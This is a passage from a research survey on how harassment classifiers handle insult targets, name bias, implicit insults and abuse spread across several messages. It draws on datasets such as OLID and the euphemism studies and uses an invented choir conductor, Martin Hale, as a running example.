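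Better wording can't resolve cases that people themselves disagree about. Gemma 4 labelled some posts as rude that another model, Qwen 3.5, labelled as safe. When two of the researchers reviewed these posts, they agreed on which label was better only 40% of the time. A company can write a rule that picks one side, which may make its classifier more consistent, but many users will still think the rule is wrong.

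To find unclear rules, Chakrabarti and colleagues ask a language model to reword a policy, then label the same texts under both versions and examine those whose labels differ. If "demeaning" and "belittling" produce different verdicts on "Martin can't conduct", the policy needs a definition or an example. The method detects only inconsistency, so it misses a wrong verdict that both versions produce.

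Results also depend on how well the model follows the policy. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 on random Bluesky posts when it used its own taxonomy. Adding Bluesky's policy to the prompt raised this to 0.24, mostly because the model flagged fewer harmless posts. Llama 4, the general-purpose model that Llama Guard 4 came from, scored 0.44 with the same policy. Shieldstral, which Mistral built to accept new policies, caught 96% of the harmful posts but flagged 34% of all posts, and only 7% of the posts it flagged were harmful.

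These figures are based on fewer than 30 harmful posts, and many posts included images, so they may not apply to a chatbot's replies. Still, the developer of the choir app shouldn't assume that adding "personal insults" to Llama Guard's list will work. The same rule is worth testing on a general-purpose model, with plenty of harmless messages in the test.

Adding text to a prompt doesn't always improve a model's decisions. OpenAI found that adding policies to a prompt caused small but meaningful losses in accuracy. Bluesky's policy contained 177 rules, and when the researchers asked Gemma 4 to cite the rules behind its verdicts on moderated posts, half of the rules were never cited. An audit of reclaimed slurs, discussed in a later section, found that adding definitions changed models' justifications more than their decisions.

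Some errors come from missing information. For example, a model can't learn from a policy whether Martin really took the ticket money. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out of CoPE's training rules that depend on whether a claim is true or on guessing an author's intentions. Even a simple rule against insulting choir members fails if the message mentions only "our glorious leader" and the model can't work out that this means Martin.

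## How a classifier recognises who is being insulted

"This printer is garbage" and "Martin is garbage" contain the same hostile word, but only the second attacks a person. A classifier therefore has to identify what a hostile word refers to as well as recognise that it is hostile, and it can be good at one of these tasks but poor at the other.

Whether a classifier flags an insult as harassment often depends on who the target is. ShieldGemma's definition of harassment requires that the target be another individual, while OpenAI's covers any target. Rules with exceptions require more detail about the target. For example, if a chatbot may roast its user but not Martin Hale, something has to identify which of them a joke is about. OpenAI's moderation model doesn't return the target's identity.

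### The three questions of OLID

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, extended Waseem and colleagues' distinction between directed and generalized abuse into a labelling scheme. They applied it to 14,100 English tweets, which form the Offensive Language Identification Dataset, or OLID. Annotators answered up to three questions about each tweet:

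1. Is it offensive? Insults, threats and swearing all count, and an attack may be veiled.
2. If it is offensive, does it have a target? Swearing about a bad day doesn't.
3. If it has a target, is that an individual, a group, or something else, such as an organisation or event?

The "individual" label covers famous people, named people and unnamed participants in the conversation, so an insult to a senator gets the same label as an insult to a choir conductor. Of the 4,089 tweets with a target, 61% attacked an individual, 28% a group and 11% something else.

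Many of the tweets in OLID came from searches for phrases such as "you are", "she is" and "he is". Insults in OLID therefore probably refer to their target with a pronoun more often than insults in ordinary conversation do.

Zampieri and colleagues give no agreement figure for the individual class. In a trial on 21 tweets, five annotators reached a kappa of 0.83 on the first question, whether a tweet was offensive. In the full dataset, the first two annotators gave identical answers to every question for about 60% of tweets, but this figure doesn't show which questions they disagreed on.

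The three models in the original paper had F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.76 for identifying attacks on individuals. They found 86% to 94% of the tweets that attacked an individual, but only 61% to 68% of the tweets they labelled "individual" actually attacked one. The models did only a little better than labelling every targeted tweet "individual", the most common label, which would have given an F1 score of 0.64. They recognised almost none of the attacks on organisations, events and the like.

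### Results since 2019

A public contest on OLID, described in *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019), produced better results and some evidence that the tasks require different skills. The team that came first at recognising offensive tweets came 18th at identifying the type of target. The team that came first at separating targeted from untargeted offence, using keyword rules, came 76th at recognising offensive tweets. Some of this may be luck, because the test sets for the two tasks about targets had only 240 and 213 tweets.

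The table gives macro F1 scores.

| System | Offensive? | Targeted? | Individual, group or other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Best contest entry for each question, 2019 | 0.829 | 0.755 | 0.660 |
| Separate BERT model for each question, 2026 | 0.795 | 0.716 | 0.557 |
| Multilingual BERT, 2026 | 0.795 | Not tested | 0.623 |

BERT is a small language model that researchers often train to classify text. The third row comes from *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and Sun, 2026), which also ran its three models in sequence. About a fifth of the errors began with the first model. If it classified an insult as harmless, the other two never processed the tweet.

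The last row comes from *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (Alothman, Benhidour and Kerrache, 2025) compared XLNet with BERT. XLNet did better on the first two questions but slightly worse on the type of target.

These newer results don't beat the 2019 winner, but they don't show that seven years of progress have failed to help, because the researchers used the same generation of models as the contest's winners. A current large model might do much better. The third question also has three possible answers, one of them rare, which lowers the score. For a harassment classifier, mistaking an insult to a company for an insult to a group of people may matter less than mistaking an insult to Martin for an insult to a printer.

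### From "you" to a private joke

Insults identify their targets in different ways, and some of these require much more knowledge than others.

The simplest cue is "you", as in "You're a talentless fraud." On social media, "you" usually means the person receiving the reply. In a chatbot's answer, it usually means the user, but if the user asked for a message to send to someone else, it means the recipient. A classifier given only the answer can't distinguish these two cases. "You" can also mean people in general, as in "You'd have to be an idiot to park there."

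A username identifies one account, but the account's owner may not be the target of the insult. One tweet in OLID, a dataset of tweets labelled for offensive language, contains two usernames and the question "What is wrong with these idiots?" The writer thanks God for one of the users, and annotators decided that the tweet attacked a group. Zampieri and colleagues also replaced every username with the same placeholder, so a model trained on OLID can learn that a tweet mentions an account, but not which account.

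The model first has to recognise an ordinary name as a name, and some names are also words. A martin is a bird, and "hale" means healthy. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that language models can miss ambiguous names in a significant share of cases, even in short texts with a single name in the first sentence. The paper is about privacy tools, which fail to remove a name if they miss it. A harassment classifier that misses the name might still flag "Martin is a pathetic fraud" for its wording.

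When an insult uses a pronoun, a classifier also has to work out which words refer to the same person, which linguists call coreference resolution. "Martin thanked Peter for his solo. He sounded like a dying goose" probably insults Peter, since he sang the solo, but the grammar also allows Martin. If a system scores the sentences separately, the sentence containing the insult has no name in it.

The hardest cue is a description that only acquaintances understand, such as "whoever chose that waistcoat on Saturday". *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), a later round of the contest, states that an individual target "can be explicitly mentioned or it can be implicit". Martin's choir would know that the waistcoat remark meant him, but an annotator who has never met them can't work that out, and neither can a classifier that has only the message.

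A classifier often doesn't need to identify who is being insulted. To flag "Whoever chose that waistcoat is a hopeless clown", it only has to recognise that somebody is the target. It has to identify the person when the rule depends on who they are, for example when users may mock themselves but not others. Some insults are worded so that they don't appear to refer to a person. "Something at the front of the hall smelled again on Thursday" could be an insult to someone who was there or a complaint about the drains.

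### A detector that requires "you"

A classifier can make fewer mistakes about the target by accepting only the simplest cue. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that took this approach on Reddit between November 2019 and April 2020. Bots replied publicly to people who had insulted someone, with messages that tried to calm the argument. The team wanted as few false alarms as possible because each one would have meant scolding an innocent person.

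A comment counted as an insult only if it passed two tests. A BERT model trained on 4,000 labelled comments had to classify it as an insult, and a separate rule then had to detect what the team called a "you construction". The rule analysed the comment's grammar to find a second-person pronoun that was probably the subject of a verb, as in "You were late" but not "that response was yours". It also required a word from a list of insults with a close grammatical link to the pronoun or verb.

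On a test set in which about half the comments were insults, the BERT model alone had a precision of 88% and a recall of 60%. It wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless comments. If only one comment in twenty were an insult, the same error rates would lead the model to flag 30 insults and 76 harmless comments in every thousand, a precision of 28%.

Suppose the rule then removed nine in ten of the false flags and one in five of the correct ones. Precision would rise to about 76%, and recall would fall to 48%. These removal rates are invented, since Hemphill and colleagues report precision and recall for the model alone, but recall can't rise at any rates because a second requirement can only remove flags. Precision improves if the flags the rule removes are wrong more often than the ones it keeps. This seems likely here, because the rule would reject "This printer is garbage" and "He called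 me a worthless idiot."

Hemphill and colleagues acknowledge that their system didn't detect insults without a second-person pronoun, so it would miss "Martin is a worthless idiot." It would also miss some insults that have one, such as "Would anyone even notice if you stopped coming, Martin?", which contains no word that belongs on a list of insults.

This is a reasonable trade-off for a bot that interrupts quarrels, since people in a quarrel tend to insult each other directly. It would work badly as a check on a chatbot, because users often ask chatbots to write about someone, and a cruel poem about Martin could insult him without ever addressing him.

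### Swapping one name for another

If a classifier accepts names, the name itself can change the score. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) gives the example of a toxicity model that scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90, "I hate Katy Perry" at 0.80, "I hate Taylor Swift" at 0.74 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. With a threshold of 0.75, the model would have flagged the sentences about Timberlake and Perry but allowed those about Swift and Rihanna.

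The researchers' main test used 1,000 real comments from each of four collections, two from Facebook and one each from Reddit and a fitness forum. In each comment, they replaced a "he" or "she" with the names of controversial public figures, one at a time, and compared the scores.

On average, the highest and lowest scores for the same comment with different names were 0.10 to 0.12 apart. That gap exaggerates the usual effect because it compares the two most extreme names, and the standard deviation was only about 0.02. On the Reddit comments, some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average compared with the pronoun, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Comments naming politicians and actors tended to score higher than those naming musicians and athletes.

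Small changes still matter near a threshold. To measure this, the team compared A, the set of comments flagged with the original pronoun, with B, the set flagged with a particular name:

Label distance = 1 − (number of comments in both A and B) / (number in A or B or both)

If a model flags ten comments with the pronoun and ten with the name, and eight are the same, then twelve comments are flagged in at least one version, and the distance is 1 − 8/12, or about 0.33. The average distance across names ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of flagged comments could change their label. This is a loose reading, because in the example the distance is 0.33 but only two of the ten original flags disappeared, and two other comments were newly flagged.

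Names changed the score most in comments that were otherwise less toxic, so the score for a mild insult may depend more on whose name is in it than the score for heavy abuse does.

A classifier is sometimes right to change a sentence's score when only the name changes. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should receive different scores. They also chose controversial people because their names were likely to carry strong associations, so the effect could be smaller for an unknown person such as Martin Hale.

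Nobody seems to have published the same test on current harassment classifiers. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) ran the closest version on language models in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences, such as one saying a person "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". Seven models judged whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the politician, in six languages.

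Every combination of model and language gave inconsistent answers when the name changed. The models favoured politicians on the left and in the centre over those on the far right, and the larger models had stronger biases. Replacing the politicians with fictional people made the answers more consistent, but women's names still got slightly better ratings, and Russian and non-Western names got lower ones. Private people may therefore still be affected to some degree.

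This test measured sentiment, not harassment, and Elbouanani and colleagues leave hate speech detection for future work. Their models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, are also out of date. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) ran a swap test on commercial moderation services, but it swapped words for groups. In one example, "Being Asian is fun" received an average toxicity score of 0.21, compared with 0.33 for "Being White is fun".

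The evidence for newer models is only indirect. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, asked three models to rate job applicants for leadership from notes that mentioned only their hobbies. Giving an applicant a celebrity's name raised the rating by 0.28 points out of ten with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.22 with GPT-5.6 Luna, though the GPT result was weaker in a check on held-out names. The name made no difference with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Names can evidently still affect some models' judgments, but a leadership rating is a poor guide to how a model would score an insult.

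*A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) describes software that finds people's names in real texts, replaces them with common names from a chosen country and counts how many of a classifier's labels change. Researchers could easily adapt this procedure to test how a current moderation model handles insults aimed at private people.

### Masked names and template sentences

Masking in the training data for OpenAI's 2022 moderation model may have affected how the model handled names. Markov and colleagues masked potential personal information in texts from real traffic before choosing which ones to label. They don't specify what the masking covered, but it would normally include names.

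The other is a set of template sentences, written to correct an error in an early version of the model. That version classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, apparently because the words often appeared in hateful training texts. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and "[subject] is narrow-minded", then filled the gap either with a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe.

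The pairs teach the model that a negative word and a group's name can be hateful in combination, even though neither is hateful by itself. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. But when the team also trained the model to represent public and production texts in similar ways, adding the same examples lowered the score slightly, from 0.491 to 0.476.

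Markov and colleagues didn't test how masking affected the model's handling of named individuals, so what follows is inference. Masking could have made the model fairer by giving it fewer chances to associate a particular name with abuse, but it could also have given the model less training in recognising names as targets. Both effects may be small, because the model had already learned from a large body of ordinary text and the public part of its training data may have contained plenty of names.

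A more obvious gap is that the templates, as described, don't show how to score "Martin is selfish" for harassment. The sentence is about one person, not a group or an object, and shouldn't count as hate. A model trained on the templates might learn that "selfish" matters mainly when the subject is a group, and so underrate mild insults to one person. Other training examples could have prevented this.

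### What a name leaves out

Even a classifier that correctly identifies "Martin Hale" as the target can't tell from the name whether he is a private person or a public figure. The difference matters because people need more room to criticise a minister than a choir conductor. Large language models can often supply this information from memory. Wang and Song found that their three models recognised 93% to 99% of 995 famous people by name.

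The same models were less reliable about people who weren't famous. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered that it recognised 20% of invented names, GPT-5.6 Luna 14% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 5%. A guard model with this tendency could treat Martin as a public figure and allow abuse it should flag.

A private person can also share a celebrity's name. Wang and Song wrote short texts about ordinary people with famous names and told the models to label only what the text supported. When a text didn't mention an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the person the celebrity's occupation 17% of the time. For example, it classified an ordinary person named Sheryl Crow, who liked long walks and vegetable gardening, as an entertainer. The other two models didn't do this.

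Replacing the name with a placeholder stopped the mistake, and so did adding a one-sentence warning about shared names. A placeholder would also keep a harassment classifier from favouring one singer over another, but the classifier could then not tell an insult to a finance minister from an insult to Martin unless the rest of the text mentioned their jobs.

A classifier also can't tell from a name whether a claim about that person is true. Some of Wang and Song's texts contradicted what the models had learned about a celebrity, for instance by giving the celebrity's name to a plumber in Winnipeg. The models never substituted the remembered fact, which was correct because the task was to label the text. But a classifier that works this way would accept a false accusation against a famous person even if it had learned the truth about them.

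## Insults without insulting words

The sentence "Martin never lets the score get in the way of his conducting" insults Martin by name without using a rude word. Readers need to know that conductors are supposed to follow the score to recognise the insult. A classifier can detect Martin's name and still label the sentence a compliment.

Waseem and colleagues called such abuse implicit, and later researchers usually define it as abuse without slurs, profanity or other plainly abusive words. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) points out that this definition is approximate, because people disagree about how obvious an insult is. The definition does make implicit abuse easy to count, since software can check for such words.

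Much of the evidence on such insults comes from three studies led by the computational linguist Michael Wiegand. *Implicitly Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) examines existing datasets, *Implicitly Abusive Comparisons* (Wiegand, Geulig and Ruppenhofer, 2021) tests classifiers on comparisons, and *Euphemistic Abuse* (Wiegand, Kampfmeier and colleagues, 2023) tests classifiers on euphemisms.

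### Forms of implicit insult

Mock praise is a kind of sarcasm. The euphemism study gives the example "You are excellent at breaking things". To recognize the insult, the reader has to notice that nobody wants to be good at breaking things. A classifier that relies on the word "excellent" will classify the insult as praise.

To understand an unflattering comparison, such as "You sing like a dying bird", the reader has to work out which quality of the bird the writer means, in this case its noise. Similar wording can be harmless. In the comparison study, "You look like an overfed cat" counts as abusive and "You look like a shocked cat" does not. The first criticises somebody's body, while the second describes how somebody feels and might express concern.

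A euphemism replaces a blunt insult with something milder, such as "No one would describe you as a hero" instead of "You are a coward". The literal statement is true of most people, so the reader has to work out why someone would say it.

Condescension treats someone as less capable than they are. "Well done, Martin, you got us all to the end" would be kind if Martin were a child conducting a choir for the first time, but if he has led the choir for years, it implies that nobody expected even that much of him.

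Insinuation suggests something damaging without stating it, often through a question. "Did Stevie Wonder choose these models?" insults the models' looks, but readers must know that Stevie Wonder is blind to recognize the insult. "Has anyone counted the ticket money since Martin took over?" is even harder to classify, because a treasurer might ask it innocently.

A coded term is a word whose insulting meaning only some readers know. For example, "Karen" is an ordinary name and also a stock name for an entitled, complaining woman. Some coded terms are known only within a small group. If someone in a choir once compared Martin's face to boiled ham, members who remember the remark will understand that "The ham was on form tonight" refers to him, but a classifier would probably take it for a comment about food.

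Some insults keep the insulting word but alter its spelling. People can usually still read the word, but a classifier may miss it because it breaks up into different tokens from the ones in the training data. Markov and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2022 moderation model was weak on typos and deliberate alterations, even though its training data naturally included misspelled words. They noticed this weakness while reviewing individual texts and partly corrected it, but they didn't report how much detection fell, so the size of the effect is unknown even for that model.

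### A few words carry the verdict

Markov and colleagues tested which words OpenAI's model relied on by removing tokens from training texts step by step until the model's score dropped below 0.8. On average, this cut a text from 722.3 characters to 15.9, roughly the length of "worthless idiot". A few words were enough to produce a high score, even with almost everything else removed.

The team compared the remaining fragments with other companies' classifier results and with keyword lists, and estimated that about 97% were unsafe. The model was therefore mostly relying on the right words, which helps in detecting explicit abuse. But "So good of Martin to join us. We'd missed the smell" contains no fragment that is unsafe on its own. "Smell" is harmless in most messages, and the insult comes from putting the two sentences together.

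The test is only indirect evidence about implicit abuse, because it included only texts that initially scored above 0.8. It also covered all of OpenAI's categories, and much of a 700-character text may have been unrelated to the violation. Still, the test makes the invented score of 0.14 given earlier for the remark about the smell look realistic.

Relying on particular words can also lead a model to flag harmless text. Of 21 training texts that contained "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, which may be why the model sometimes scored the phrase alone as hate. *Hidden behind the obvious* connects this error to another, in which a model misses abuse because the text lacks a keyword.

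### Why training data contains so few of these insults

Training data with enough implicit insults could correct this. But abuse is rare, so researchers often collect examples by searching for words or topics that tend to go with it, and a search for insulting words would miss an insult like "You sing like a dying bird".

Wiegand and colleagues checked the abusive texts in eight English datasets against a list of abusive words. Depending on the dataset, between 33% and 77% of the texts contained at least one word from the list. The share was 54% in OLID, a set of tweets labelled by type of target, and 77% in the comments from a Google contest, some of which OpenAI used to train its first moderation model.

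The team then read 2,500 abusive texts that contained no word from the list. About 27% expressed stereotypes about groups or accused them of crimes and other wrongs. Only 4%, or roughly 100 texts, used euphemisms, rhetorical questions, comparisons or sarcasm. A model trained on such data has many examples of prejudice against groups to learn from, but very few of the sort of remark people might make about Martin.

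The researchers couldn't assign 24% of the texts to any type, often because the meaning depended on a picture or link that the dataset left out. Another 15% did contain an abusive word that the list had missed.

These forms may be more common in real life than in the datasets. Wiegand's team also looked at a collection of comparisons that other researchers had compiled to study sentiment. It contained 359 negative comparisons about "you", and about half were abusive without using an abusive word. Annotators may notice explicit abuse more readily, but Wiegand's team doesn't know how much of the imbalance in the datasets comes from this.

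Searching for texts by topic can find more implicit abuse, but it also gives a model shortcuts. If every text that mentions football in a dataset is abusive, a model can do well by flagging every mention of football. In one dataset, more than 80% of the question-and-answer jokes were abusive, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the format without understanding the joke.

Wiegand and colleagues recommended smaller datasets that each cover one type of implicit abuse and include harmless examples that closely resemble the abusive ones. The comparison and euphemism studies follow this approach.

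### Tests on comparisons and euphemisms

For the comparison study, 98 crowdworkers completed openings such as "Your face is like". They wrote insults in one task and negative but harmless comparisons in another, where the sentence had to fit a situation, such as noticing that a colleague had come to work with a severe cold. Five different people then labelled each sentence by majority vote, without seeing the situation. Wiegand and colleagues removed openings that predicted the label, such as "You are as big as", which always led to an insult. The final dataset had 500 abusive and 500 harmless comparisons.

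The euphemism study was larger. Crowdworkers reworded 97 blunt insults without using any abusive words. For example, "You are boring" became "You make watching paint dry an activity to look forward to." Others received only the beginning of a euphemistic insult and completed it harmlessly. For example, they completed the opening of "I am glad we can only meet as often as we do" as "I am glad we can spend time together." The crowdworkers wrote more than 10,000 sentences. Wiegand and colleagues removed near-duplicates and other unsuitable sentences, and kept 640 abusive and 1,157 harmless ones.

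The table gives macro F1 scores out of 100.

| Judge | Comparisons | Euphemisms |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer every time | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Model trained on tweets with mostly explicit abuse | 63.7 | 57.9 |
| Perspective | Not tested | 62.6 |
| Model trained on the new dataset | 70.1 | 64.5 |
| Best fully automatic method | 72.2 | 71.3 |
| One person | 77.6 | 78.3 |

The last row compares one randomly chosen annotator with the majority of five. Its score of about 78 means people often disagreed about these sentences, so no classifier could have matched everyone. The best automatic methods came within five to seven points of that score.

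Perspective's F1 score of 62.6 makes it easy to miss how few insults it caught. Its macro recall was 52.2%. This measure averages recall on abusive and on harmless sentences, so a classifier that never flagged anything would get 50%. Together with Perspective's precision, the result implies that it flagged only about 30 of the 640 euphemistic insults, or 5%. Nearly all of its flags were correct.

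The results also depended heavily on the choice of harmless sentences. When Wiegand and colleagues replaced them with ordinary non-abusive tweets in both training and testing, the score for the same type of model rose from 64.5 to 95.7. The model could probably reach the higher score by separating invented remarks about "you" from tweets, without recognising any insults. A company that tests its classifier on a mixture of insults and everyday conversation could get a similarly inflated score.

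A list of well-known phrases wouldn't have helped much either, because only 4% of the euphemistic insults used a set expression such as "You are not the sharpest tool in the box." Most (73%) attributed a strange quality or habit to the target, as in "Your main hobby must be letting life pass you by." When people marked six features of this kind by hand, a simple statistical model using only those features scored 75.6, close to the human result. The team couldn't get software to identify the features well enough, so recognising them was evidently much of the difficulty.

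Even in the comparison study, many of the insults could be recognized by their words. Software ranked the comparisons by how close their words were in meaning to known abusive words, and 92% of the top 50 were abusive. The best classifier made more mistakes when no single word helped. It missed "You talk like someone who is just learning to read" and wrongly flagged "Your hands are like a shaky washing machine", perhaps because comparisons with machines are usually mocking.

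One method in the euphemism study used GPT-3, an early large language model, to generate 100 continuations of each sentence. After "You are a master of doom and gloom", it generated "You are a self-absorbed whiner." A classifier trained on explicit abuse then checked the continuations, and the system flagged the original sentence if enough of them were abusive. This method scored 68.4 without training on euphemisms, while a classifier trained on the same explicit abuse scored 57.9 on the sentences alone. GPT-3 often put the hidden meaning into plain words, which the classifier could detect.

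Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their classifiers were small models, BERT and a close relative. The test was also artificial, since crowdworkers invented the insults, which all addressed "you" and made sense without background. Remarks that need background, such as those about the ham or the ticket money, would be harder to detect.

### What models missed on GitHub

*Beyond Binary Moderation* (Dev, Sultana and Bosu, 2025) tested larger models on comments from GitHub, where programmers share and review code. The dataset contained 1,000 neutral comments and 440 sexist or misogynistic ones, with 40 in each of 11 categories. The category closest to a personal insult, Discredit, covers disrespectful criticism of someone's skills or intelligence.

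GPT-4o did best. The team tried 20 versions of the instructions, and the last contained 33 examples and detailed rules about sarcasm and tone. With that version, GPT-4o flagged 77% of the sexist comments and only six of the 1,000 neutral ones.

GPT-4o did much worse on Discredit. It put only 7 of the 40 comments in the right category and labelled 21 as neutral, so it failed to flag more than half of them as sexist. The remarks it tended to miss included "nice try, leave coding to the pros". "Nice try" can be real encouragement, and the reader has to infer that the person addressed isn't one of the pros.

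The overall result may be too optimistic, because Dev and colleagues improved the instructions by studying mistakes on the same dataset they used for the final scores. They also found 146 of the comments by searching GitHub for keywords, which probably left out some of the subtlest cases.

Detecting harassment also differs somewhat from detecting sexism. "Nice try, leave coding to the pros" is condescending whoever receives it, but it is sexist only if it plays on the idea that women can't code. GPT-4o might have flagged more of these remarks under a rule against belittling anyone, or it might still have missed them because the wording is polite.

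### Would a stronger model close the gap?

Companies that replace old classifiers with stronger models may still miss insults like "We'd missed the smell." A current chatbot could probably easily explain why that sentence is an insult, but explaining an insult on request is easier than flagging it among thousands of ordinary messages. Asking what a sentence implies suggests that it has a hidden meaning, a hint the model doesn't get from a general instruction to detect harassment.

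For *Beyond Negative Stereotypes* (2025), Lommel, Eder and colleagues collected about 11,000 sentences with nothing openly negative in them, such as "Women make good cooks". The sentences were about five groups, and members of each group labelled them as abusive or not. When the researchers swapped one group for another in the basic version of each sentence, 44% of the labels changed.

GPT-4 then judged the sentences in response to several different questions.

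| Question for GPT-4 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Is the sentence offensive? | 63.9 |
| Could it have a negative connotation for the group? | 66.0 |
| Is it possibly offensive? Answer yes at the slightest suspicion. | 67.4 |
| For comparison: one person | 76.9 |

The difference between the first and third questions was larger on the basic sentences, which don't have words like "some" or "many", with scores of 65.9 and 72.7. Lommel and colleagues suggest that the plain question may make GPT-4 too reluctant to call a sentence offensive.

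GPT-4's written answers were also more useful than its verdicts. A smaller model trained on the human labels scored 64.2, and 70.2 when each sentence came with GPT-4's answers to five questions, including its reasons. GPT-4 itself scored below 70.2 with any single question. As with GPT-3's continuations, a second model did better when the first had spelled out some of the meaning.

In the GitHub study, a joke about "Karen's clients" was still classified as neutral with the fifteenth of 20 versions of the prompt. After Dev and colleagues added a rule about gendered stereotypes and an example similar to the joke, all three models flagged it, and GPT-4o gave the correct reason. GPT-4o also initially recognised none of the comments in a category called Victim Blaming. After the team renamed the category Dismissing, described the behaviour it covered and added examples, GPT-4o recognised 34 of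 the 40 comments. The models could evidently make the necessary inference, but only when the prompt directed them to it.

Sometimes the explanation was wrong. GPT-4o classified a joke about somebody's fat mother as neutral because it "expresses concern about health without mocking or insulting". Asking for an explanation before the label would not have prevented this mistake.

Telling a model to flag anything at the slightest suspicion could also produce mostly false alarms in ordinary traffic. More than a third of the sentences in Lommel and colleagues' data were abusive, but harassment is much rarer there. The model might flag "Well done, Martin, you got us all to the end", for example, which is usually praise.

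There is little evidence on newer models. In the test of different moderation criteria described earlier, GPT-5.2 missed most comments with harmful intent even when the prompt was about intent. Some labels may have been wrong, but the result suggests that a stronger model can still depend heavily on wording.

Other recent papers report problems with detecting implicit abuse but provide little evidence about current models. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes progress on implicit hate speech as limited, and *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4o often misreads hateful metaphors. Both summarise earlier research on abuse of groups, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* also found that the moderation models it tested performed poorly on subtle bias, and an audit of commercial services, discussed in a later section, found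 that the services missed coded hate speech. Language models, like people, can write implicit abuse that classifiers miss.

Researchers could test the reply about stronger models fairly easily. They could give a 2026 model the sentences from the euphemism study twice, once with an ordinary harassment policy and once with a question about what each sentence implies. If the model explained nearly all the insults correctly but flagged only half, developers could have it state the implied meaning before giving a verdict, although this would take more computing power. If it also misread the insults, changing the instructions would help much less. The researchers would also need some new insults, because the dataset is public and the model may have trained on it.

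"Has anyone counted the ticket money since Martin took over?" could be an innocent question or an accusation against Martin. A model could explain both readings well, but choosing between them would require information about who was asking and what they had said before. Neither version of the test would therefore settle what to do about the question.

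## Abuse that no single message shows

Unlike an insinuation, some abuse isn't contained in any single sentence. A stalker can frighten someone with a series of friendly messages, and a smear can consist mostly of opinions and true statements. To recognise either, a classifier may need information from outside the text, such as what the same person wrote last week.

### Four polite messages

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to polish four short messages to Martin Hale over two weeks. Martin answers none of them. The scores below are invented.

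| Day | Message | Harassment score |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | "Hi Martin, I saw you at the station this morning. The 7.52 looks nice and quiet." | 0.02 |
| Thursday | "I see you've moved to the 8.20. Hope the extra sleep is doing you good!" | 0.03 |
| Tuesday | "The new front door looks great. Green really suits the house." | 0.02 |
| Friday | "What a shame you missed the start of Anna's recital. She played beautifully." | 0.04 |

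Any one of these messages could come from a friendly neighbour, but together they show Martin that somebody knows which train he takes, noticed when he changed it, has looked at his house and has watched his daughter perform. He may have changed trains to avoid the sender. Some of the messages in *Counterman v. Colorado* were just as ordinary. An English court could consider Martin's four messages together as a course of conduct.

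A system that scores each message separately and keeps the highest score gives the series 0.04. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would catch the series but also flag a great many harmless messages.

Combining the scores doesn't help much either. If each score were an independent probability of harassment, the chance that at least one of the four messages was harassment would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.96), or about 0.11. By the same formula, a hundred messages to a close friend, each scoring 0.02, would score 0.87 together. The formula mostly measures how much people write to each other. The connection between the 7.52 and the 8.20 should worry Martin, but the system loses that connection when it turns each message into a number.

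### Scoring the whole series

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a formal definition of this problem. They study the misuse of chatbots, for example by splitting a forbidden request into innocent questions, but the definition also fits harassment. A conversation S, made up of turns t₁ to tₙ, has to meet three conditions:

1. The conversation as a whole breaks the policy.
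2. max g(tᵢ) < τ
3. max G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ

The function g scores a turn alone, G scores it given all earlier turns, and τ and θ are the two thresholds. With τ at 0.5, Martin's messages easily meet condition 2. G might score the four messages 0.02, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.85, which would meet condition 3 if θ were also 0.5.

Read literally, condition 3 is easy to meet, because anyone could write a function that flags exactly these four messages and nothing else. It is useful only if the same function also does not flag harmless conversations. If Martin had answered the first message with "Much quieter! Join me tomorrow?", the rest could be small talk between commuters. The scorer therefore needs his replies, or the lack of them, as well as the dates and the fact that one person wrote all four messages.

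A chatbot's developer has the drafts but may not know whether the user sent them or how Martin reacted. If the user starts a new chat for each message, each conversation contains just one draft, and only a score for the whole account could connect them.

Such a scorer is also hard to test. Mishra and colleagues point out that in one dataset, the conversations that build up to harm gradually all have three user messages, while the direct attacks used for comparison have only one. A program that counts messages can therefore tell them apart perfectly. In their own benchmark, every conversation has eight user messages, and the harmful conversations are matched with harmless ones on the same topics. A harassment test could likewise pair four messages from a stalker with four from a neighbour.

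### Experiments with context

In 2020, researchers still had no basic figures on how often context changes people's judgment of a comment. For *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two groups of crowdworkers. One group read each comment alone, while the other also read the discussion's title and the previous comment. This context can reveal that "Great argument!" is sarcasm rather than praise.

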